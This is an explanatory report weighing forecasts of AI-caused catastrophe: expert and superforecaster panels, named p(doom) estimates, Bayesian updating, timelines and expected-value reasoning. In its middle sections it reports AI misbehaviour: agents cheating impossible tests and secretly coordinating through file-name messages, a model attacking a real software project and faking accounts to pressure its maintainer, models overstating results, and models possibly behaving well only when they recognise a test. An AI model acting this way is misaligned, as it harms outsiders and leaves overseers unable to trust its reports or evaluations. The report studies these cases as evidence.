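Superforecasters who gave extinction a low chance because powerful AI seemed far away have lost much of their reason for doing so, while those who thought people would cope with it whenever it came still have theirs. Forecasters with good records also don't always give low odds. A commenter on the tournament's announcement pointed out that Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an outstanding record, gave higher odds of an AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster.

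### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In May and June 2026, it asked them about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work.

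| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are conditional probabilities, so an overall figure for the century would fall somewhere between 2% and 10%, depending on how likely each future is. The panelists were asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid description fitted best, and their forecast was 23%. The panel's first report presented this as a 23% probability of the rapid future. That was a mistake, because a person can be nearly sure that rapid progress won't happen and still expect 23% of a panel to say that it has. The institute corrected the wording after a reader objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*.

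Superforecasters, the group that doubted in 2022 that AI would improve quickly, have changed their views more than experts since the panel began. Both groups rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and farming is a 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups also saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

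Another group of experts sounds far more alarmed. A Delphi study in late 2025 surveyed 272 experts in several rounds, letting them revise their answers after seeing the group's. They judged 18 of 24 AI risks each more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 if things went on as usual, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). With practical safeguards in place, they still put five risks above 10%.

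"Catastrophic" here means something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while the panel's threshold of 10% of humanity is more than 800 million deaths. The panel's median expert also gave a smaller disaster, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened at all, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance by 2031, roughly similar to the Delphi figures for single risks, so the two groups of experts may not disagree much.

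People who work on existential risk give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders in that field who were attending a gathering gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One of the organizers accepted a critic's point that the guests had been chosen partly for a shared outlook. The 241 AI models that Kauk questioned gave a median of 10%, probably learned in part from polls like these.

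### Named people and their numbers

Newspapers mostly skip the medians and quote famous individuals. Their numbers cover different events, as the table shows.

| Person | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | p(doom), no date given |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome |
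| Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" (said in 2023) |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | about 50% | extinction, no date given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 95% | p(doom), no date given |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | none | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |

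Hubinger's estimate is the easiest to trace. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed the warning on X, writing, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported the time limit correctly. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post but then described it as a chance of destruction "by 2030". A 10% chance by the end of 2030 implies more than twice the yearly risk of a 10% chance over the decade to 2036.

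Hinton gave his range on CNN in August 2026, but said in the same interview that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Headlines tend to report the range without this caveat.

Several of the other figures are second-hand. Scribner gives Amodei's range as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, while Shendruk lists the same figures as p(doom), which she defines as the chance of extinction. Klainerman attributes Irving's figure to an interview and takes Williams's from a news report. Bengio's appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for halting the race. Yudkowsky's comes from Shendruk's list, though he wants people to stop using p(doom). The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate is given as 99% in one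 place and 99.99% in another, which changes humanity's chance of survival from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

LeCun's view is often reported as "effectively zero", but his own comparison with nuclear war allows for higher estimates. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of nuclear holocaust could accept the comparison and still put the risk from AI at 2%.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. His forecast has a deadline and a fairly clear event but no number, and "high" is as vague as Yudkowsky's "pretty shocked".

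Many of these people have money at stake. Shendruk suspects that talk of extinction serves the industry because it distracts from harms that AI is already doing, such as the deepfake scam that cost an 86-year-old woman nearly $1 million. Such talk also makes the product sound powerful. But it invites governments to restrict the product, so a company that wanted to avoid regulation would do better to keep quiet. Founders who call the danger remote also have businesses to protect, and safety nonprofits use high estimates to raise money, as Carrico complained in 2007. One can find a motive for every figure in the table. As a rough check, researchers in industry and in universities both had a median of 5% in Grace's survey. Working for a company doesn't seem to change the typical researcher's estimate much, though owning a large part of one may.

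### Whether averaging helps

Shendruk also rejects the medians, writing that combining expert predictions is "just turning a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". The tournament gives some evidence against this. On the 38 settled questions, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and this didn't require any single forecaster to be reliable.

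Averaging works because some errors cancel. Suppose each guess is the truth plus an error everyone shares and an error specific to that person. Averaging *n* guesses divides the typical size of the personal error by √*n* and leaves the shared error unchanged. The 1,321 answers to Grace's first question had a standard deviation of 23 points, and 23/√1,321 is about 0.6. The mean of 16.2% therefore estimates the average answer of researchers like these to within a point or so. It could still differ from the actual risk by any amount if the researchers share an error, perhaps because they all read the same books or find extinction equally hard to imagine.

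Averaging guesses can only combine information that the guesses already contain. Forecasters guessing the price of hydrogen had years of prices to study, and each had noticed something slightly different. For extinction by AI, they have no such record and must rely on arguments, analogies and each other's opinions. Those may be worth something, and a researcher who has watched AI systems fail and improve for ten years presumably knows things that an outsider doesn't. But in 2022 the superforecasters, a large and careful group, collectively gave AI a 2.3% chance of the Olympiad result it achieved three years later. Asking another eighty of them would probably have produced much the same number.

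## Revising the odds as AI systems change

Anyone who estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe has to decide how much each new result, such as AI's Olympiad gold, should change that estimate. Bayes' rule gives an exact answer if they can say how likely the result was under each competing view.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The rule is a single multiplication:

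new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The rule for revising odds follows from multiplying conditional probabilities. The probability that the claim is true and the evidence appears equals both P(claim) × P(evidence given claim) and P(evidence) × P(claim given evidence). Setting these products equal for the claim and for its opposite, then dividing one equation by the other, cancels P(evidence), which is usually the hardest term to estimate.

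Premise 2 of the build-first argument is that a superintelligence will not be friendly by default. Someone who starts at even odds and then learns that an AI model behaved badly in a test might judge that behavior twice as likely if the premise is true as if it is false. Their new odds would be 2 to 1, or 67%. A critic who also starts at even odds might put the ratio at only 1.1, because AI models misbehave in tests for many ordinary reasons, and would reach 52%. Both calculations are correct and the two agree about what the model did, but they disagree about the ratio, as people usually do in disputes over this kind of evidence.

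Anyone who chooses a ratio for bad behavior must also revise the estimate after good behavior. Suppose the ratio of 2 comes from giving bad behavior an 80% chance if the premise is true and a 40% chance if it is false. The chances of good behavior are then 20% and 60%. That is a ratio of one-third, which should lower an estimate of 50% to 25%. The critic, who puts the chances of bad behavior at 44% and 40%, would drop only to 48%. Somebody who becomes more worried when a model misbehaves but no less worried when it behaves well is breaking the rule.

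Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence is valid only if the pieces are independent of each other both when the claim is true and when it is false. Three independent reports with a ratio of 2 each would move even odds to 8 to 1, or 89%. If all three repeat the same underlying fact, they count as one report and move the odds only to 2 to 1, or 67%.

### The forecasts for arrival

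The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, has publicly revised its estimates more often than almost anyone. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that figure to 75%. At 65%, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

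The group's later forecasts use two milestones. An automated coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A superhuman AI researcher exists when the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
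| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors: probably in 2027 |

The April change comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added new methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* but barely moved their dates. The large jump came less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They also gave a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to this report's definition of superintelligence. The forecast that a superhuman researcher will probably come in 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development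 much.

Lifland and colleagues' biggest reason was an estimate by METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do. METR thought Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches 2 to the power 0.8. The same calculation gives 1.2 for the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 for the top.

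Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold requires much more than a 1.7-fold rise in each employee's output, because progress also depends on computing power, and faster staff still have to wait for experiments to run.

Lifland and colleagues then forecast the arrival of the superhuman researcher in several ways. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending the gains that staff report from using AI gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's own figures on automation gave late 2027. When they kept only the simulated futures from their existing model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median arrival date was February 2027.

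Keeping only the futures that fit the evidence is an application of Bayes' rule, and it works if the model is sound. But even in the most aggressive version of this model, Kokotajlo's, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. If a rival model had put the chance at 40%, the speed-up would be more than 10 times as likely under the rival. The speed-up is therefore also evidence against the model that produced the February date. Lifland and colleagues considered whether the model's settings or its structure were wrong, but reached no strong conclusion.

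The methods also share evidence. METR's estimate is about Anthropic, and one of the extrapolations uses Anthropic's automation figures, so their agreement is less convincing than agreement between independent sources would be.

### Why Erdil expects a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI is improving fast. In a discussion with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam and guide robots through simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. But his median date for full automation is 2040, and he sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that surpasses every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

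Their main disagreement is about a "software-only singularity", a version of Good's intelligence explosion in which the stock of computer chips stays fixed and the supply of real data stays roughly fixed. Better AI systems find ways to use the same resources more efficiently, which yields still better systems. To count as an explosion, this loop has to continue through many orders of magnitude and produce something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give that more than a 10–20% chance in the next three years.

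Kokotajlo expects AI to take over the whole research process soon, and thinks it slightly more likely than not that this will happen in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot. Present systems have obvious weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do to learn the same thing, but he expects these to disappear fairly quickly once progress speeds up. Erdil's argument is a reason to doubt this, because better software alone would not fix a weakness that requires more chips or more real data.

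Erdil's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and Kokotajlo's lower limit of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, so one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would bring Erdil to that limit. Both agreed that the gap was not huge and that the world needs a plan in either case. Paul Christiano's estimate falls between theirs. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. His estimate covers a shorter period than Erdil's and a more specific event.

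### How much AI research AI already does

Evidence about the feedback loop should come from AI research itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its models to rate the work, which people still supervised. Campbell (2026) kept the verb in quotation marks in the headline *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The meaning of "leads" matters a good deal here, because leading a quarter of the work is different from supplying a quarter of the ideas.

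The research group Epoch AI tested AI models' research ideas directly, in an experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It started from a recent paper in which human researchers introduced a training method that lets an AI teach itself from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave the same problem to AI models that had never seen the paper, let them run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and compared their improvements with the human one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short of a full solution, even though they already knew of the method.

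The two results are compatible because an AI could lead much of the work at an AI company without inventing a good training method. Most of that work is writing code, running experiments and finding out why they failed. To illustrate with invented ratios, someone assessing the claim that AI will take over AI research by the end of 2027 might give the 26% result a likelihood ratio of 3 and the failed test a ratio of one-half. Multiplying them gives 1.5, which raises a probability of 50% to 60%.

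Epoch also tried to automate its own staff's jobs, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models scored 65% on average when graded by Epoch's standards for people. In November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch gave the newer Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82%. None of the six models it graded fully met the standard on any task. A model that scores 82% may save a researcher a lot of time, but someone still has to find where its work falls short.

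How easily people can check the result seems to explain much of this unevenness. METR measures an AI's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a clear error in its author's forecast, which had put the horizon about 4 times longer on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check than on METR's usual tasks. It now seems to be about 20 times longer. On tasks picked at random from inside AI companies, it is 2 or 3 times shorter than on METR's. The horizon is therefore roughly 40 to 60 times longer on the easily checked tasks than on ordinary company work.

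That gap helps explain why people who use the same systems give such different accounts of them. After the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted superintelligence by 2030 in an essay, one reader wrote that he used AI at work every day and that "this is not what I am seeing at all." In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) conceded much of this. He had argued for a year and a half that the models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. Both the reader's experience and Anthropic's 26% can be accurate. The forecast depends on whether AI research is more like the easily checked tasks or more like the reader's job. It includes both kinds of work, since a program can measure whether a new training method works, but choosing which method to try takes judgment.

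Lee and Thompson (2026), in *The five most important debates in AI right now*, list four things that would have to be true if AI were close to improving itself without human help. First, AI's coding would be getting faster and better every few months. Second, AI would be moving from narrow tasks to open-ended ones. Third, engineers would be handing over more of their work to AI with no loss of quality. Fourth, researchers at the leading laboratories would judge AI's work better than that of the best human coders, and outside evaluators would agree. The first is plainly happening. Epoch's results count against the second, at least for research, and show why the fourth requires outside evaluators.

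Outsiders are finding the job harder, though. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's report on publicly available models, and its full title adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Epoch's experiment shows one reason. It needs a discovery the model has never seen, so nobody can reuse a paper for a clean test once a model has learned of the human method.

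### Carrico's "if" in 2026

Carrico argued in 2007 that a "when" far enough off amounts to an "if". Forecasts now put the date much closer. Erdil, who argued the sceptical side in his discussion with Kokotajlo, has a median of 14 years until full automation, which is within the working life of most people now employed. Carrico's odds were close to zero. Someone who started at 1 in 1,000 would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 250 to reach even Erdil's 20% for the period before 2029.

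The AI Futures Project has also partly answered Carrico's demand to know in what way the machine would be smarter. It defines its milestones without the word "intelligence", by whether a company would rather fire its human staff or give up the AI. The milestones still don't measure the many dimensions of smartness Carrico had in mind, and an AI that beat every researcher at improving AI might be poor at much else.

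As of December 2026, nobody has shown that automated research would start the feedback loop Kokotajlo expects, and Erdil's estimate implies that it probably won't before 2029. People could also decide to stop AI development, a possibility the shortest forecasts explicitly exclude. Neither doubt supports odds near zero. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected the revisions that followed METR's estimate, along with responses from many sceptics who were unpersuaded.

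### Gowers and the question of wants

The arrival of superintelligence is only the first premise. On the second, MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) claims both that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals and that those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to reject the first of these claims.

In January 2025 Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky. Gowers mainly argued that an AI could want to kill everyone only if it could want things at all, and that it was not at all clear it could. The recording never came out. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) guesses that this was because he had offered only "layer-1" arguments, the objections people think of when they first consider a subject, which have well-known replies. He had avoided reading more, partly because he feared it would give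 him moral duties he did not want.

He began to reconsider in 2026, when Jacob Tsimerman, whose classification of extinction scenarios appears earlier in this report, asked him to join the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He agreed because he did not know how worried to be, and he still does not argue for any particular level of risk.

Gowers now splits the danger into three conditional steps, which Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, writes as a formula:

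P(doom) = P(AI has wants) × P(it wants to kill us, given that it has wants) × P(it is able to, given both)

Gowers puts the first factor at "basically 100%". By a want he means "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", which the system has because of its training, and not an inner feeling. People already say a cat wants to come in when they have only seen it scratching at the door.

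Cheung's evidence includes the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, named after a company that hosts AI models. He retells it from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of AI agents a test of hacking skill. The test's designers estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had trained the agents to be very persistent, and those with impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat. One of them found that it could leave messages for other agents in file names in a shared store of software, and used the first message to ask for help. About 1,200 agents ended up on the resulting message board, and within hours they could produce the answer to any task.

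Nobody had told the agents to organize. Under Gowers's definition they clearly had a want, to pass the test, and it produced behavior that their makers neither intended nor expected. This answers his old objection, but it changes the total less than it may seem to, because the definition is so wide. A chess program's moves also look like behavior that fulfills an aim. If "wants" covers chess programs, the first factor is close to 1, but the second has to cover every such system, and nearly all of them have no aim that involves killing anyone. Someone who used to put the chance of richer, more human wants at 20% cannot switch to Gowers's definition, raise the first factor to 100%, leave the second unchanged and conclude that the danger is five times as great.

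### An attack on a real software project

A more troubling case involved a person outside the test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found that no harm resulted.

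In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute replayed the situation with changes. The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when asked separately about such an attack, the model often answered that it would be harmful. Anthropic's reply, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

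A critic can still argue for a ratio near 1, because the institute had switched off the safeguards and was testing hacking, which made an attack on something likely from the start. The replays weaken this argument, since information that would have stopped a decent human tester did not change the model's behavior. They also bear on the hope that a more intelligent machine will be kinder. The model's answers about harm were often right, but it still attacked, which fits Yudkowsky's original case for premise 2.

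Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. This should lower the estimate, since good behavior has to count as evidence if bad behavior does. But their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from better values, but it may not if it came from recognizing the test. The lower attack rate fits both explanations, so on its own its likelihood ratio is not far below 1.

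### Whether training can produce good conduct

Anthropic has direct evidence that some good conduct can be taught. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people well on ethical dilemmas. Although this training was about advising others, the models' own misbehavior fell to about zero on a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

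Kutasov and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach of training models directly on cases like those in the test. Test scores improved but the results of separate audits did not, as one would expect if the models had learned the answers to one kind of question. Teaching the reasons seems to have generalized better.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models, was more cautious in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The earlier success is an exception to this pattern, but a superintelligence would need training that carries over reliably to situations its makers never thought of.

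These experiments are mainly evidence about premise 4, that people can design AI to be friendly. Premise 2 concerns what happens by default, so it is consistent with a model that behaves well only after months of careful training. The chatbots that critics of the Singularitarians sometimes cite against premise 2 have had a great deal of this training. A model that was kind without it would be much better evidence.

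On premise 4, Christiano thinks that building better graders and fixing the ways models cheat them will help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't give any single current method better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The overall odds could still be better than even, but only if the methods don't all fail for the same reason.

### From present models to a superintelligence

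Evidence about today's models is relevant to a superintelligence to the extent that the same causes will shape both. Evidence on automated AI research is relevant to the odds that one will arrive, because people who expect an intelligence explosion expect it to begin with systems like today's. A rising share of automated research at Anthropic is a step they predict, while a failure to invent new methods suggests that a superintelligence may take longer to arrive.

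The general findings about how AI systems behave apply to a superintelligence better than the specific measurements do. Training can give a system aims that its makers did not intend, as in the Hugging Face incident, and a system can answer questions about harm correctly and still cause harm. Neither finding depends on the models being weak, so both should worry anyone who plans to build a superintelligence by similar training. The attack rate in the institute's replays and the near-zero score on fictional dilemmas come from particular models in situations that people could stage. A superintelligence would have options that no current test includes, and if it hid its aims, it could pass the tests anyway.

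Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how much the mostly pleasant behavior of present AI systems indicates about later ones that greatly outnumber and outthink people. Doubt about its relevance weakens both reassuring and alarming evidence. In the earlier example, bad behavior had an 80% chance if premise 2 is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that present models are relevant, and that if they are not, bad behavior has a 60% chance either way. The two chances become 70% and 50%, and the ratio between them falls from 2 to 1.4. Bad behavior would then raise the estimate to 58% instead of 67%, and good behavior would lower it to about 38% instead of 25%.

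The behavior of an actual superintelligence would shift the odds more than any other observation. Geoffrey Irving argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that the answers to the main questions will come too late. If he is right, people will have to decide what to do while the evidence is still too weak to settle their disagreements.

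## Weighing small odds against enormous stakes

People who have to act on weak evidence often use expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 10% chance of winning $50 has an expected value of $5. The Singularitarians made the same calculation with lives instead of dollars and used the result as a reason to give money.

### Eight lives for a dollar

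Salamon multiplied four guesses to get a 7% chance that current work on AI saves humanity, which The New Atlantis misreported as the risk from AI. She combined the 7% with about 7 billion lives, which gives 490 million expected lives, and concluded that people should fund the Singularity Institute. Two years later, the Singularity Institute (2011) posted a fundraising appeal on LessWrong, and a reader quoted her claim below it: "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives."

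At the estimated rate of eight lives per dollar, the appeal's $250,000 goal would save two million people. One reader thought any rough calculation with such a result was probably wrong. Another said that if the claim were true, he would be giving his money to the institute. A third converted it into roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance that doubling the institute's budget for a year would avert extinction, and didn't find that obviously crazy. This is nearly the same claim, but stating it in lives per dollar makes it sound like a swindle rather than a long shot.

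Salamon warned her audience not to trust the calculation too much, but also said that the bargain seemed robust. She later lowered her estimate, though she still thought it high, and said she would no longer call any particular calculation robust.

Gowers made a similar calculation in October 2026 for the mathematicians' safety institute he had agreed to advise. He wrote that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, since a thousandth of the world's 8.2 billion people is 8.2 million. Reducing a 10% risk by a thousandth of its value would save only a tenth as many. Gowers doesn't claim that mathematicians can achieve this reduction. Tsimerman, who founded the institute, admits that a treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more, especially in the short term.

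### The price of stopping goofog

Carrico wrote his 2007 parody in reply to Roko, a blogger who had compared transhumanists to the man in a ship's crow's nest. Roko admitted they might well be wrong about what was over the horizon, but wanted people to take it seriously and make contingency plans. Carrico invented Professor Zed, who may release a deadly brown vapor called goofog from his underground jungle laboratory. The Technotastic Institute for Stamping out Goofog and Other Arbitrary Awfulnesses wants a billion dollars to stop him. The story's promoter admits it is probably nonsense, but asks what if there is a 5% chance that it's true. He raises the death toll from one billion to two billion and then five billion, explaining that he can make it as high as he likes in a thought experiment.

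A 5% risk of a disaster that would kill five billion people means 250 million expected deaths. If a billion dollars were certain to prevent the disaster, it would cost $4 per expected life saved. But a donor also needs to know how likely the money is to prevent it.

| Chance that $1 billion stops the goofog | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 250 million | $4 |
| 1 in 1,250 | 200,000 | $5,000 |
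| 1 in a million | 250 | $4 million |

The middle row matches a real alternative. In 2021 GiveWell said that, very roughly, the programs it recommended averted a death for about $5,000. A donor who could give to those programs should therefore fund the goofog institute only if its chance of success is better than 1 in 1,250. The bottom row is 800 times worse than that, but some governments might still accept it. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*

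The money could also do harm. A commenter on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) asked what would happen if a charity trying to reduce existential risk caused the catastrophe. Suppose the goofog institute has one chance in a million of stopping Zed. If it also has one chance in 19 million of accidentally releasing goofog in a world where Zed never would have, the expected benefit is zero. Nobody could measure either chance well enough to know which was larger.

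Jones, an economist at Stanford, includes the effectiveness of spending as a term of its own. His rough formula for how much a country should spend on reducing the risk from AI, relative to what it consumes, has three factors:

effectiveness × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The 0.01 means that spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current size. The 1% is the chance of extinction, and the 180 is the $10 million value of a life divided by an average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. The result is about 1.8% of national income, and it counts only people already alive. In Jones's fuller model, the best level of spending averages more than 8% of income across many simulations, but it falls to zero in some cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

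Jones offers the 0.01 only as a plausible lower bound. If the right figure is 0.0001, the answer drops from 1.8% to 0.018%. An error of the same proportion in the 1% risk would matter exactly as much, but people argue about the risk far more than about what money can do to reduce it.

### Pascal's mugging

In the 17th century, Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal bliss outweighs the burden of religious observance, so a sensible person should believe in God. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives a standard objection, that many religions promise eternal bliss to their own believers. Their infinite rewards therefore appear to cancel out.

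In October 2007, the month of the goofog parody, Yudkowsky published his own version, which uses finite numbers. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people by magic if refused. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it. The stranger's number has one more arrow and is far larger still.

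The threat is almost certainly false, but adding one more arrow multiplies the victims enormously and makes the story hardly more complicated. Anyone who lowers a story's probability only in proportion to its complexity will therefore find that the expected deaths keep growing, and will have to pay. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than hand over the money. He worried about an AI that followed the calculation literally, and said he had no satisfactory solution. One reader objected that paying might be as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them. Yudkowsky's post had already noted that unless the two chances cancel exactly, even a minute difference between them, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, determines the decision.

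*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that he will, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal sensibly answers that a bigger promise is less believable, since the mugger probably doesn't have that much money.

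The mugger then says he has magical powers and asks how likely he is to keep a promise, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal expects to gain 100 days and lose 1, so he hands over the wallet. He loses because he agreed to a fixed probability before he knew the size of the promise, which meant giving up the good answer he had used earlier.

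Carrico's salesman does the same thing when he keeps the odds at 5% and raises the deaths from one billion to five billion. But he can't raise them much further, because the death toll can't exceed the world's population.

That limit disappears if the sum includes people who might live in the future. In *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), Karnofsky mentioned an estimate of roughly 10⁵⁰ future lives if humanity settles the stars. At that number, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would be worth 10 billion lives, more than everyone now alive. Karnofsky called the number guesswork and doubted that creating a life is as good as saving one. Yudkowsky agreed that it is not quite as good, but thought the difference was less than a factor of ten.

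### Karnofsky's adjustment

Karnofsky had already proposed an answer to the mugger in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Most people would choose a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5 stars, because three reviews are weak evidence. Karnofsky thought donors should treat estimates of a charity's impact the same way. They should start from a prior (what they would expect a gift to achieve before seeing the estimate) and move away from it only as far as the quality of the estimate justifies.

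If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow normal distributions (bell curves), Bayes' rule gives an exact formula:

adjusted value = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here m and s are the prior's mean and standard deviation, x is the estimate, and e is the standard deviation of its error. The result is a weighted average of m and x in which a noisier estimate gets less weight. Karnofsky had asked Dario Amodei, the future head of Anthropic, to work it out.

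Suppose the prior has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates that an action is worth 10. If the error is also 1, the adjusted value is 5. If the error is 10, it is about 0.1. When the error is as large as the estimate x, the formula reduces to x/(x² + 1), so a claim of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 is worth about 0.001. Under this rule, each arrow the mugger adds to his number lowers the adjusted value of his claim.

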